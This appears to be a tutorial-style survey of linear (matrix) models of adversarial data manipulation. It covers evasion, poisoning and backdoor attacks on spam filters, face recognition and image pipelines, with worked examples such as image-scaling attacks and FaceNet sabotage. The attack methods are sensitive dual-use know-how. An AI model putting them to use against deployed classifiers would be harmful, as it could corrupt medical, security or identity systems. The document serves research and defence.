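# Linear models of adversarial data manipulation and what a matrix can express

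## Data as vectors, and where an adversary can change them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. A spam filter, a malware detector or a medical dosing model computes its output from numbers that describe an email, a file or a patient. Someone who can alter those numbers, or the object they describe, can often alter the output. Much of the research treats such tampering as a small vector added to the input. In a linear model of manipulation, the adversary instead picks a matrix A, and the learning system receives Ax in place of the input x. The change a matrix makes depends on the input, whereas a fixed added vector shifts every input by the same amount. For example, a matrix that halves one feature lowers it by ten when its value is twenty and leaves it unchanged when its value is zero.

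### From emails and images to a data matrix

A common way to turn a text into numbers is to count its words. In *Document Analysis*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, Park, Bou-Rabee and Boyd (2025) fix a dictionary and let entry i of the vector be the number of times word i appears. They first strip word endings, so that "cat" and "cats" count as one word, and drop very common and very rare words. One sample document contains "harry" and "magic" three times each and does not contain "stock", while another contains "stock" and "bankrupt" three times each. A reader can guess the topics from the counts alone, though the counts don't record word order. Some systems divide each count by the total to get frequencies, so adding one word lowers the frequency of every other word in the text.

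The resulting list of d numbers is the example's feature vector, written as a column x. Features can also measure things other than words. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Spambase* (1999), a public collection of 4,601 emails, has 57 features per email: 48 word frequencies, six character frequencies (including those of the exclamation mark and the dollar sign) and three measures of the length of runs of capital letters. An image becomes a vector when its pixel values are put in a list. An 8-by-8 black-and-white image gives 64 numbers, with 0 for black and 1 for white, and a colour image needs three numbers per pixel.

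Stacking the examples, one per row, gives the data matrix X with n rows and d columns. For Spambase, X has 4,601 rows and 57 columns. Because the examples are rows, replacing every x by Ax turns X into XAᵀ, where the transpose Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying X on the left by a matrix instead replaces each example by a weighted sum of examples.

### Linear classifiers, margins and losses

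A linear classifier gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted features. With weights w, the score of an example is

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

and the classifier answers +1 (spam, say) when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative. Many versions also add a constant offset to the score. One can fold the offset into w by giving every example an extra feature that always equals 1.

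The margin is the label times the score, y(w·x). It is positive when the classifier is right, and its size measures by how much. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(w·x)), turns the margin into a penalty. It is zero once the margin reaches 1 and grows in a straight line below that, so a correct answer with a thin margin still costs something. Take three emails with two features, the counts of "free" and "meeting", and the weights w = (0.5, −1):

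| Email | "free" | "meeting" | Label | Score | Margin | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The classifier gets the first two emails right and misses the third.

Learning means choosing w to make some total penalty small. Least squares picks the weights that minimise ‖Xw − y‖², the sum of squared gaps between scores and labels. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the equations XᵀXw = Xᵀy, which for the three emails are

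13w₁ + 7w₂ = 5 and 7w₁ + 9w₂ = 1.

The solution is roughly w = (0.56, −0.32), and with these weights all three scores have the right sign.

Ridge regression minimises ‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖², where the second term penalises large weights. This adds λ to the two diagonal coefficients in the equations. With λ = 2 they become 15w₁ + 7w₂ = 5 and 7w₁ + 11w₂ = 1, and the weights shrink to about (0.41, −0.17). Papers scale the two terms differently, so the same λ can give different weights. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) divides the squared error by n and halves the penalty, so its λ has to be 4/3 here to give the same weights.

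The shrinkage helps on new data when there are many features. Park and colleagues fitted a ridge regression to 6,218 Yelp reviews with a dictionary of 1,000 words. On new reviews, its typical (root-mean-square) error was about 0.92 stars, against 1.28 for always guessing the average. They also trained a classifier to separate sports articles from other texts, and it mislabelled around 2 per cent of the test documents. The word "olympics" had the largest positive weight and "harry" the most negative. Anyone who sees such a list knows which words to add to a text to change its label. Spambase has the same weakness. Its legitimate mail came from its collectors' own work and personal files, so the name "george" and the area code 650 indicate that a message is not spam.

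### What a matrix does to a vector

Entry A_ij of a matrix is the amount that each unit of old feature j contributes to new feature i. For two features,

new x₁ = A₁₁x₁ + A₁₂x₂ and new x₂ = A₂₁x₁ + A₂₂x₂.

Below, a semicolon separates the rows of a matrix. The identity matrix I = [1 0; 0 1] leaves every vector unchanged, so it represents no tampering. The matrix A = [1 0; 1 1] keeps the count of "free" and adds one "meeting" for every "free". It turns email 1 from (3, 1) into (3, 4). Under the weights (0.5, −1), the score falls from 0.5 to −2.5, and the spam passes as legitimate. Email 2 doesn't contain "free", so it stays the same. An email with neither word would stay the same under every matrix, since multiplying the zero vector by a matrix gives the zero vector.

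For a linear classifier, multiplying the input by A has the same effect on the score as leaving the input alone and replacing the weights w with Aᵀw, because w·(Ax) = (Aᵀw)·x. Here Aᵀw = (−0.5, −1), and these weights give the original email a score of −2.5, the same score w gives the manipulated email.

The inverse of a matrix A, written A⁻¹, undoes A, so that A⁻¹Ax = x for every x. A 2-by-2 matrix [a b; c d] has an inverse exactly when ad − bc is not zero. For the matrix [1 0; 1 1], ad − bc is 1, and the inverse is [1 0; −1 1], which takes (3, 4) back to (3, 1). A defender who knew A could use its inverse to restore every email.

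The matrix B = [1 1; 1 1] is not invertible. It sends both (3, 1) and (1, 3) to (4, 4), so nobody can tell from the output which email went in. The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors that it sends to zero. For B, these are the multiples of (1, −1). Two inputs give the same output exactly when their difference lies in the null space, as (3, 1) − (1, 3) = (2, −2) does. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its outputs. B has rank 1 because all its outputs lie along (1, 1), while an invertible 2-by-2 matrix has rank 2. For a square matrix with d columns, the rank and the dimension of the null space add up to d.

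Rank also matters to the learner, because the least-squares equations have a single solution only if the data matrix has rank d, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. If an adversary applied B to all three emails, the two columns would become identical, and infinitely many weight vectors would fit equally well. Ridge regression would still have a single solution, because adding a positive λ to the diagonal guarantees one for any data.

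### Evasion and poisoning

An adversary can change the data at two stages. In evasion, the adversary changes the inputs to a trained model. In poisoning, the adversary changes the training data so that the resulting model makes errors later. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, sorts attacks by this division first. It also covers backdoor attacks, which need access at both stages because the adversary plants a pattern in the training data and later includes the same pattern in an input to the trained model.

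Vassilev and colleagues trace the evasion of linear classifiers to work from 2004 on linear spam filters. They also report a more recent case in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Blurring, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, is a matrix multiplication, and so is blacking out a fixed patch. A linear model can therefore describe at least some of what real attackers do.

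Poisoning, which changes the training data, can do more damage per altered example because it affects every later prediction. In an early attack on spam filters, the adversary sent spam containing many words from ordinary mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages. Jagielski and colleagues attacked linear regression models, including one that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Their attack changed the predicted doses of 75 per cent of patients, by an average of about 93 per cent. The attack injected new examples, which adds rows to the data matrix. Multiplying the features by a matrix changes only existing rows, so results about injection do not necessarily apply to it.

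### Goal, knowledge and permitted changes

A claim that a classifier is safe means little without a threat model, which specifies the adversary's goal, knowledge and permitted changes.

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three attack goals. An attack on availability degrades the system for everyone, an attack on integrity produces the particular errors the adversary wants, and an attack on privacy extracts information about the training data or the model. Models of data manipulation concern the first two. The goal must also be expressed as a precise formula. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) point out in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* that an input that barely crosses the decision boundary is a poor attack, because a small shift of the threshold defeats it. Their adversary therefore minimizes the classifier's score.

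An adversary's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the adversary knows the training data and the model in full, to black-box, where the adversary can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. In gray-box attacks, the adversary has partial knowledge and may, for example, know the features but not the weights. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge. Researchers assume it mainly to find out how badly a system can fail, since a defence that holds against a fully informed adversary also holds against one who knows less but has the same powers. An adversary can also make up for some missing knowledge. In the limited-knowledge setting of Biggio and colleagues, the adversary collects similar data, labels them by querying the target where possible, trains a substitute classifier and attacks that.

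A matrix model replaces the part of the attack model that specifies the permitted changes. Biggio and colleagues let the adversary move an input anywhere within a maximum distance of the original. Against a linear classifier, the best direction is then the same for every input, since the score falls fastest along −w. But distance only roughly approximates what an adversary can do. In a PDF file, removing content may break the file, and adding content can change several features at once. A distance limit does not capture such links between features without further constraints. An off-diagonal entry in a matrix expresses at least the simplest kind of link, in which one feature changes in proportion to another.

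### Why the permitted changes form a set of matrices

If the permitted changes form a well-defined set, the worst an adversary can do is a maximum over that set, which one can try to compute. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) do this for data poisoning in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. Their set contains every version of the training data in which the adversary has altered at most a given number of examples, either within fixed bounds or arbitrarily. They search it for the version that does the most harm after training. That version is the strongest permitted attack, and the harm it does is a guaranteed upper limit for all permitted attacks.

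With matrices and a fixed linear classifier, the calculation can be very short. Suppose the adversary may use any matrix [1 0; t 1] with t between 0 and 1, adding up to one "meeting" per "free". The margin of email 1 is then 0.5 − 3t. It is lowest at t = 1, where it equals −2.5 and the hinge loss is 3.5. The same reasoning works for any number of features, because the margin is a sum with one term for each entry of A:

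y(w·Ax) = Σ y wᵢ A_ij xⱼ, summed over all i and j.

If every entry has its own permitted interval, the adversary sets each one to whichever end makes its term smaller. No search is necessary.

Poisoning is harder because the weights depend on A. Jagielski and colleagues write it as a two-level problem in which the adversary chooses the data while anticipating the weights the learner will compute from them. Their method makes the data more harmful step by step, but may not reach the worst case. Sosnin and colleagues find the exact worst case, but so far only for small linear models, and for one fixed starting point and order of the training examples.

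Any such guarantee is unreliable if the set of matrices leaves out something the adversary can do. Including matrices that no real email or file could produce makes the worst case too pessimistic.

An adversary who applies A and then B has applied the single matrix BA, so a sequence of manipulations is no harder to analyse than one. The order matters, since with the two matrices above, BA = [2 1; 2 1] turns email 1 into (7, 7), whereas AB = [1 1; 2 2] turns it into (4, 8). The rank of a product never exceeds the rank of any of its factors, and once one step has merged two emails into the same vector, no later matrix can separate them.

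## Scaling, deletion, substitution and mixing written as matrices

A manipulation is easier to write as a matrix A one feature at a time, because column j of A shows what one unit of feature j becomes. For example, if an email contains "free" three times, "complimentary" zero times and "meeting" once, then x = (3, 0, 1).

### Changing, deleting and moving word counts

Scaling multiplies each feature by its own factor. Its matrix is diagonal, with zeros everywhere off the diagonal. The matrix [1 0 0; 0 1 0; 0 0 2] doubles the count of "meeting", changing the email from (3, 0, 1) to (3, 0, 2). Dividing by the same factors restores the original unless one of them is zero. Scaling cannot introduce a new word such as "complimentary", because a count of zero stays zero under any factor.

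Deletion puts a zero on the diagonal. The matrix [0 0 0; 0 1 0; 0 0 1] removes "free" and gives (0, 0, 1). An email with thirty mentions of "free" would give the same result, so nobody can recover the original count. In a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008), Amir Globerson and co-authors write deletion as the entry-by-entry product x ∘ (1 − α), where α has a 1 for each deleted feature and a 0 for the rest. This is the same as multiplying x by a diagonal matrix with 1 − α on its diagonal. Their examples include camera pixels that die over time, so deletion may result from failing hardware rather than a deliberate attack.

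Substitution moves an entry within a column. In the identity matrix the first column is (1, 0, 0), and each "free" stays a "free". Moving the 1 down to the second row gives

T = [0 0 0; 1 1 0; 0 0 1],

and Tx = (0, 3, 1). The second row now has two ones, because the new count of "complimentary" is the old count plus the old count of "free". The adversary can also replace only some of the words. With (1/3, 2/3, 0) as the first column, the email becomes (1, 2, 1). A defender who knows the fraction can undo this partial replacement, since the remaining third of "free" reveals how many there were. After a full replacement, an email that began as (3, 0, 1) looks the same as one that began as (0, 3, 1).

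Swapping two features requires a permutation matrix, which has exactly one 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. The matrix [0 1 0; 1 0 0; 0 0 1] swaps "free" and "complimentary". Like the substitution matrix T, it turns the example into (0, 3, 1), but the two matrices give different results for an email with both words. The swap turns (3, 2, 1) into (2, 3, 1), while T turns it into (0, 5, 1). A second swap restores the original. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) uses swaps as a simplified model of rotating and shifting an image, which move pixel values around more than they change them.

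### Deleting a direction

The information that someone wants to remove is often spread over several features. A projection deletes a direction instead of a coordinate. For a direction v of length 1, the matrix I − vvᵀ subtracts from x its component along v, which is (v·x)v. Take v = (1, −1, 0)/√2, the direction that separates emails with more "free" from emails with more "complimentary". Then

I − vvᵀ = [½ ½ 0; ½ ½ 0; 0 0 1],

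and the email becomes (1.5, 1.5, 1), as does (0, 3, 1). The projection keeps the total count of the two words and erases the difference between them. Subtracting the component twice, with I − 2vvᵀ, reverses the difference, and for this v the result is exactly the swap matrix.

Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023), in *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, used projections to sabotage the face recognition system FaceNet, which turns each photograph into a vector of 512 numbers and matches two photographs when the angle between their vectors is small enough. To make FaceNet confuse two people, they projected out the difference between the two people's average vectors, which moves both averages to the same point. To hide one person, they projected out that person's own average. The vectors from that person's photographs all point roughly the same way, so the projection leaves only the small differences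 between them, which point in all directions.

One attack made the network fail to match two photographs of the same person 97 to 98 per cent of the time for each of ten celebrities. The other made it identify Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson as the same person in 98.47 per cent of comparisons. In most experiments, accuracy on everyone else fell by less than 0.05 per cent.

Zehavi and colleagues build the projection from three matrices. The first rotates the coordinates so that the unwanted direction becomes the first axis. The second, a diagonal matrix with entries 0, 1, …, 1, deletes that axis, and the third, the inverse of the first, rotates everything back. A projection is therefore a deletion in different coordinates. Merging two people widens their combined cluster, which can push some pairs over the matching threshold. To narrow it again, the attack stretches the merged direction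 by a factor of about √2, which changes only one more diagonal entry.

Deleting v by projection also shortens every direction that is not perpendicular to it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) points out that if a direction u of length 1 has dot product ρ with v, its squared length after the projection is 1 − ρ². The direction of "free" alone, (1, 0, 0), has ρ = 1/√2 with the v above, so it loses half its squared length. A different matrix can delete v and leave u unchanged, but it must lengthen some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 for ρ = 0.6 and about 7 for ρ = 0.99.

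*LEACE* (2023) identifies the projections that completely hide a label from linear classifiers. A linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average feature vector. With two classes, the matrix must therefore send the difference between the two averages to zero. Many matrices do this, and the paper derives the one that changes the data least. This matrix is a projection, since applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once, but it usually lacks the symmetric form I − vvᵀ because it depends on how the features vary together. The method is meant for benign uses, such as keeping a classifier from using gender. An adversary could use the same matrix to hide the difference between spam and legitimate mail from a linear filter, although a non-linear filter might still find it.

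### Blurring, rotating and resizing images

The projection above replaced two features by their average. Blurring does something similar to every pixel and its neighbours. Words have no natural neighbours, so read (3, 0, 1) as the brightness of three pixels in a row. Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023), in *CUDA*, analyse a filter that adds to each pixel a fraction a of each neighbour, with a between 0 and 0.5. For a = 0.5 the matrix is

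[1 ½ 0; ½ 1 ½; 0 ½ 1],

and the pixels become (3, 2, 1). The same weights repeat along the diagonals because the filter treats every position alike, an operation known as convolution. Sadasivan and colleagues use it to poison training images. Their actual procedure then divides each image by its brightest value, a step that is not linear.

This blur is also a scaling in different coordinates. For d pixels, the scaling factors (the eigenvalues of the matrix) are 1 + 2a·cos(iπ/(d + 1)) for i = 1, …, d. With three pixels and a = 0.5, they are about 1.71, 1 and 0.29. None is zero, so a defender who knows a can reverse the blur. But with 32 pixels, the smallest factor is about 0.0045, and reversing the blur magnifies errors in that component about 220 times, so even rounding the pixel values can spoil the recovery.

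The manipulation matrix for rotation acts on the brightness of pixels, unlike the familiar 2-by-2 rotation matrix, which acts on their positions. A pixel of the rotated image usually corresponds to a point between four pixels of the original, and bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of those four. If the point lies a fraction s of the way across and t of the way down, the weights are (1 − s)(1 − t), s(1 − t), (1 − s)t and st. These weights depend on the angle and the position but not on the picture, so rotation by a fixed angle can be written as one matrix with at most four non-zero entries in each row. For a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, the matrix has 50,176 rows.

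Interpolation along a single line of pixels needs only two nonzero weights in each row of the matrix. The matrix [½ ½ 0; 0 ½ ½; ½ 0 ½] shifts the pixels (3, 0, 1) by half a pixel, with the last one wrapping around to the first, and gives (1.5, 0.5, 2). *Detecting and Corrupting Convolution-based Unlearnable Examples* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) multiplies images by random matrices of this type as a defence against poisoning by blur.

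Resizing also uses fixed weights, but its matrix is not square. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, report the weights with which the imaging library Pillow shrinks four pixels to two:

[3/7 3/7 1/7 0; 0 1/7 3/7 3/7].

Both (7, 0, 0, 7) and (4, 3, 0, 6) become (3, 3). For a whole image with pixel grid G, the library computes L·G·R, where L combines the rows of pixels and R combines the columns. Each output pixel is still a fixed weighted sum of input pixels, so if the pixels are written as a single list, one matrix can replace L and R. An adversary can find the weights without reading the library's code. Xiao and colleagues pass an identity matrix, multiplied by the largest pixel value, through the resizing function and read the weights off the output.

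In their attack, the victim applies the matrix by resizing every image before classifying it, and the adversary exploits the fact that many pixels have little or no effect on the result. They altered a picture of a sheep so that it would still look like a sheep at full size but look like a wolf when shrunk. Baidu's image service labelled it "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) traces the weakness to the matrix's uneven weights. In one of its examples, nine pixels are shrunk to two, and only three of the nine affect the result. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) describes a common form of bilinear resizing in which each output pixel depends on four source pixels, so when an image is shrunk tenfold in both directions, 96 of every 100 source pixels have no effect.

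### Adding a fixed amount

Suppose the adversary adds two occurrences of "meeting" to every email, so that (3, 0, 1) becomes (3, 0, 3). A matrix that triples the count of "meeting" has the same effect on this email but no effect on an email without the word. No matrix can add two occurrences to every email, because every matrix maps the zero vector to itself. This change requires an affine map, x → Ax + b, with A = I and b = (0, 0, 2).

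A constant extra coordinate turns the affine map back into a matrix. Write the email as (3, 0, 1, 1), where the last entry is 1 for every email. Then

[1 0 0 0; 0 1 0 0; 0 0 1 2; 0 0 0 1]

sends it to (3, 0, 3, 1). The 2 in the last column multiplies the constant 1, so it adds two whatever the word counts are. In general the enlarged matrix is [A b; 0 1], with b as its last column. Its last row has to stay (0, …, 0, 1). Otherwise the adversary could change the constant itself, and many classifiers use the same coordinate to store their offset.

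Stamping a patch on an image combines a deletion with an addition. *BEAGLE* (2023), a study of backdoor detection, writes the stamped image as (1 − m)·x + m·t, multiplying entry by entry. The mask m is 1 where the patch t replaces the image and 0 elsewhere. With m = (0, 0, 1) and t = (0, 0, 5), the pixels (3, 0, 1) become (3, 0, 5), and the old third value is lost. The backdoor attack in *DETOUR* (2026) adds the pattern without first blanking the image. The same patch then gives (3, 0, 6), and anyone who knows the patch can subtract it if no pixel has hit its maximum.

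Photo filters give some idea of how well a linear map describes the image changes that attackers use. *BEAGLE* tests a scanner that looks for backdoors by fitting a linear transformation to the filter that triggers them. Each test mixed 20 backdoored models with 20 clean ones. The scanner was 90 per cent accurate for the Instagram filter Nashville, which changes the values in a colour channel, but only 60 per cent accurate for Toaster. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent. Toaster may still be close to some other linear map, since the scanner tried only one template.

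Deleting a direction may also require adding a vector. If μ is the average of the data and P is the projection, *LEACE* adds b = μ − Pμ, which keeps the average unchanged. If the average email is (2, 1, 3) and P is the projection that merged "free" and "complimentary", then b is (0.5, −0.5, 0), and the example becomes (2, 1, 1) instead of (1.5, 1.5, 1). *MidSteer* (2026) uses affine maps to erase a concept, which makes its covariance with the features zero, or to reverse it, which changes the sign of that covariance.

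### Changing examples and labels

All these matrices change features, so we apply each matrix A to the data matrix X from the right, as XAᵀ. Multiplying X on the left by a matrix R recombines examples. Let the rows of X be the emails (3, 0, 1), (0, 0, 2) and (1, 2, 1), with labels +1, −1 and +1.

- R = [1 0 0; 0 0 1] drops the second email.
- R = [1 0 0; 1 0 0; 0 1 0; 0 0 1] duplicates the first.
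- R = [½ 0 ½; 0 1 0] replaces the two spam emails by their average, (2, 1, 1).
- R = [√2 0 0; 0 1 0; 0 0 1] gives the first email more weight.

The factor √2 makes least squares count the first email twice, provided that R also multiplies the labels. The equations for the weights become XᵀRᵀRXw = XᵀRᵀRy, where R appears only in the product RᵀR. Duplicating the first email and multiplying it by √2 both give RᵀR = [2 0 0; 0 1 0; 0 0 1], so they produce the same weights. If RᵀR is the identity, the weights do not change, even though every row of the data may look different. *Logistic Regression Model for Differentially-Private Matrix Masked Data* (2024) describes a privacy scheme that uses this fact to disguise individual records while preserving the results of a linear regression. The argument depends on the squared error and does not carry over to the hinge loss.

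Statisticians have long used such matrices to protect the people in a dataset. In microaggregation, which *The future of statistical disclosure control* (2018) explains, the publisher groups similar records, at least k to a group, and releases only the group averages. *Compressed Regression* (2007) replaces the records with a smaller number of random averages. The general form, in the notation used here, is

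RXAᵀ + C,

where R changes records, Aᵀ changes variables and C adds a fixed table of numbers. Slavković and Seeman (2022), in *Statistical Data Privacy*, attribute it to work by Duncan and Pearson from 1991, while *Privacy and Integrity Preserving Training Using Trusted Hardware* (2021) credits Cox, from 1980 onwards.

An adversary needs the table C to inject arbitrary new examples. Multiplication by R produces only weighted sums of existing rows, so it cannot create an email containing a word that no existing email contains. But R can append a row of zeros, which C then fills with the new email.

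To flip labels, the adversary multiplies the label vector y by a diagonal matrix of +1s and −1s. If only the third diagonal entry is −1, the labels (+1, −1, +1) become (+1, −1, −1), and multiplying by the same matrix again restores them. In a linear classifier, flipping the label of x has the same effect on the margin as replacing x by −x, because (−y)(w·x) = y(w·(−x)). If the classifier stores its offset in a constant coordinate, that coordinate must change sign too. When x holds an email's word counts, an adversary who can only edit the text cannot replace x by −x, because word counts are never negative, but one who can alter labels can get the same effect.

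### When the order matters

Let D = [1 0 0; 0 0 0; 0 0 1] delete "complimentary", and let T again replace "free" with "complimentary". If the deletion comes first, it finds nothing to delete, and the substitution then gives TDx = (0, 3, 1). If the substitution comes first, the deletion removes its result, and DTx = (0, 0, 1). The two products are different matrices:

TD = [0 0 0; 1 0 0; 0 0 1] and DT = [0 0 0; 0 0 0; 0 0 1].

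Some pairs of manipulations give the same result in either order. Scalings and deletions of single features do, because diagonal matrices commute. A change to features and a change to examples also do, since (RX)Aᵀ = R(XAᵀ).

Changes to an image's contrast and brightness do not commute. Changing the contrast multiplies every pixel by a factor, and changing the brightness adds a constant. Doubling (3, 0, 1) and then adding 2 gives (8, 2, 4), but adding first gives (10, 4, 6). *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the order matters to an attacker who combines such changes with rotation, colour shifts and small additive perturbations. Compared with a random order, searching for the best order raised the attack's success rate by an average of 9 per cent on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and 7 per cent on the image dataset ImageNet. Part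 of that gain may come from clipping, since the paper's contrast and brightness changes also cut off values outside the permitted range.

Combining manipulations can also make a stronger attack than using only one. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* constructs an input that a linear classifier gets right under any permitted swap alone or any permitted additive perturbation alone. A more limited swap followed by a smaller perturbation makes the classifier fail.

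### Moving the matrix from the input to the weights

Because w·(Ax) = (Aᵀw)·x, each of these changes to the features is equivalent to changing a linear classifier's weights. Let the weights of "free", "complimentary" and "meeting" be w = (0.5, 0.1, −1). The original email scores 0.5 and counts as spam. The substitution T changes the email to (0, 3, 1), which scores −0.7. The original email gets the same score if we replace w with Tᵀw = (0.1, 0.1, −1), which lowers the weight of "free" to that of "complimentary". Deleting a feature is equivalent to setting its weight to zero. Globerson and co-authors use this to simplify their calculation by moving the deletion factors from x to w. For an affine map, w·(Ax + b) = (Aᵀw)·x + w·b, so the added vector shifts the classifier's offset. For example, adding "meeting" twice lowers every score by 2.

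An adversary who can choose any matrix and apply it to every input is as powerful as one who can rewrite the weights. For any non-zero w and any desired weights u, the matrix A = wuᵀ/‖w‖² gives Aᵀw = u. Restricting the matrix limits which weights the adversary can produce. For example, an adversary who can only scale features can enlarge, shrink or flip the sign of individual weights, but cannot make a zero weight non-zero.

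In a neural network, the identity applies wherever a matrix sits next to a linear layer. If the first layer multiplies its input by W, then W(Ax) = (WA)x. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) uses this for defence, adding a linear transformation computed from the data as an extra layer after the input. Zehavi and colleagues instead attack the last layer of FaceNet, which is also linear. They multiply its weight matrix by their projection and leave the photographs unchanged. The altered model has the same architecture as the original and could pass for a slightly retrained version of it. A defender could notice that the last weight matrix has lost rank, but Zehavi and colleagues also describe a version of the attack that preserves the rank.

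The identity treats the weights as fixed. Training on manipulated data will produce new weights, which may cancel the manipulation or make it worse.

In the table below, "undone" means that someone who knows the matrix and any added vector can recover the original data exactly.

| Operation | Form of the matrix | Can it be undone? | Constant coordinate needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling features | Diagonal | Yes, if no factor is zero | No |
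| Deleting a feature | Diagonal with a zero | No | No |
| Replacing a feature fully | One column's entry moves to another row | No | No |
| Swapping features | Permutation | Yes | No |
| Deleting a direction | Projection, such as I − vvᵀ | No | Only to preserve a non-zero average |
| Blurring with weights a, 1, a | Same weights along each diagonal | Yes for a up to 0.5, but errors can grow | No |
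| Rotating by a fixed angle | Up to four interpolation weights per row | Usually not | No |
| Shrinking an image | Fewer rows than columns | No | No |
| Adding fixed word counts | Identity plus a fixed vector | Yes | Yes |
| Replacing part of an image with a patch | Diagonal with zeros, plus a fixed vector | No | Yes |
| Dropping or averaging examples | Left matrix with fewer rows than columns | No | No |
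| Duplicating examples | Left matrix with repeated rows of the identity | Yes | No |
| Reweighting examples | Diagonal, on the left | Yes, if no weight is zero | No |
| Flipping labels | Diagonal of +1s and −1s, acting on y | Yes | No |

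## One matrix for all examples, one per class, or one per example

A linear manipulation replaces each input x with Ax, where A is a matrix. With per-example matrices, the adversary picks a new A for each x, much as a spammer can tailor edits to each message. With class-wise matrices, all examples with the same label get the same A. A shared matrix applies to every example, much as a faulty camera filter changes every picture in the same way. Linearity restricts the adversary a great deal when thousands of examples must share one matrix, but hardly at all when each example can have its own.

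### A separate matrix can turn any example into any other

Let x be any non-zero feature vector and x' any target. The matrix

A = I + (x' − x)xᵀ/‖x‖²

turns x into x'. Since xᵀx = ‖x‖², the second term sends x to x' − x, so Ax = x + (x' − x) = x'. For example, take the spam email (3, 1), with three mentions of "free" and one of "meeting", and the target (0, 4). Here x' − x = (−3, 3) and ‖x‖² = 10, which gives A = [0.1 −0.3; 0.9 1.3]. The zero vector is the only exception, and an affine map removes even that one by adding x' − x.

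A per-example linear adversary with no further limits can therefore turn any nonzero example into any other. The model constrains the adversary only if it also restricts A. For example, a diagonal matrix cannot put a new word into an email, even if the adversary picks a different diagonal matrix for each email.

### Size limits and additive perturbations

Another common restriction limits how far A may be from the identity. The spectral norm of a matrix M, written ‖M‖ here, is the largest factor by which M multiplies the length of any vector. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. For a matrix of the form uvᵀ, both norms equal ‖u‖‖v‖.

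Suppose the adversary may use any A with ‖A − I‖ ≤ ε. The possible results Ax then form exactly the ball of radius ε‖x‖ around x. No result lies outside the ball, because ‖Ax − x‖ = ‖(A − I)x‖ ≤ ε‖x‖. Every point x' in the ball is reachable, because the matrix constructed above differs from I by a matrix of norm ‖x' − x‖/‖x‖ ≤ ε. The same argument works for the Frobenius norm.

A size-limited per-example matrix is thus an additive perturbation whose maximum length is proportional to the input's length. With ε = 0.1, the email (3, 1) can move up to 0.32, and (30, 10) can move up to 3.2. If preprocessing scales every input to length 1, this model is identical to an additive perturbation with a fixed limit of ε.

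The difference affects which inputs count as vulnerable. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) measures robustness by the length of the smallest added vector that changes an input's label, averaged over inputs. For a linear classifier without an offset, that length is |w·x|/‖w‖. A matrix that changes the label must have ‖A − I‖ of at least |w·x|/(‖w‖‖x‖), which depends only on the angle between w and x. With the weights (0.5, −1), the email (3, 1) requires an added vector of length 0.45 or a matrix with ε = 0.14. For (30, 10), the added vector must be ten times longer, but ε = 0.14 is still enough.

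In an example from Fawzi and colleagues, images in one class contain a vertical line, and images in the other contain a horizontal line and are slightly darker. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels classifies every image correctly. Yet for images of 2 by 2 pixels and a brightness shift of 0.05, adding a vector of length 0.1 is enough to flip any label. If a matrix makes the change instead, the brighter images are slightly more vulnerable (ε = 0.067, against 0.074 for the darker ones) because their vectors are longer.

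They also prove that random noise must be about √d times as long as an adversarial perturbation to fool a linear classifier with d features. Random matrices are even less effective, typically changing the score by only 1/d as much as the worst-case matrix when A − I has the same Frobenius norm. This is because the change in the score, w·(A − I)x, depends on only one direction in the d²-dimensional space of matrix entries.

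### When one matrix can produce all the targets

Let x₁, …, xₙ now be n different examples, with the subscript numbering examples instead of features, and let x'₁, …, x'ₙ be their targets. There is a single matrix A with Axᵢ = x'ᵢ for every i exactly when every linear relation among the originals also holds among the targets. That is, if c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ = 0, then c₁x'₁ + … + cₙx'ₙ = 0.

The condition is necessary because multiplying the first equation by A gives the second. To show it is sufficient, we can pick a largest possible group of originals in which no member is a weighted sum of the others. A matrix can send the members of such an independent group anywhere, so some A sends each of them to its target. Every remaining original is a weighted sum of the group's members, so A sends it to the same weighted sum of their targets, which by assumption is its own target.

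The three emails from the earlier example, (3, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 2), satisfy

(2, 2) = ⅔(3, 1) + ⅔(0, 2).

Suppose the adversary wants to change the first email to (0, 4) and leave the other two alone. The right side becomes ⅔(0, 4) + ⅔(0, 2) = (0, 4), while the left side stays at (2, 2), so no matrix can do this. The only matrix that leaves both (0, 2) and (2, 2) unchanged is the identity. A matrix can replace every "free" with "meeting", since the resulting emails, (0, 4), (0, 2) and (0, 4), satisfy the relation.

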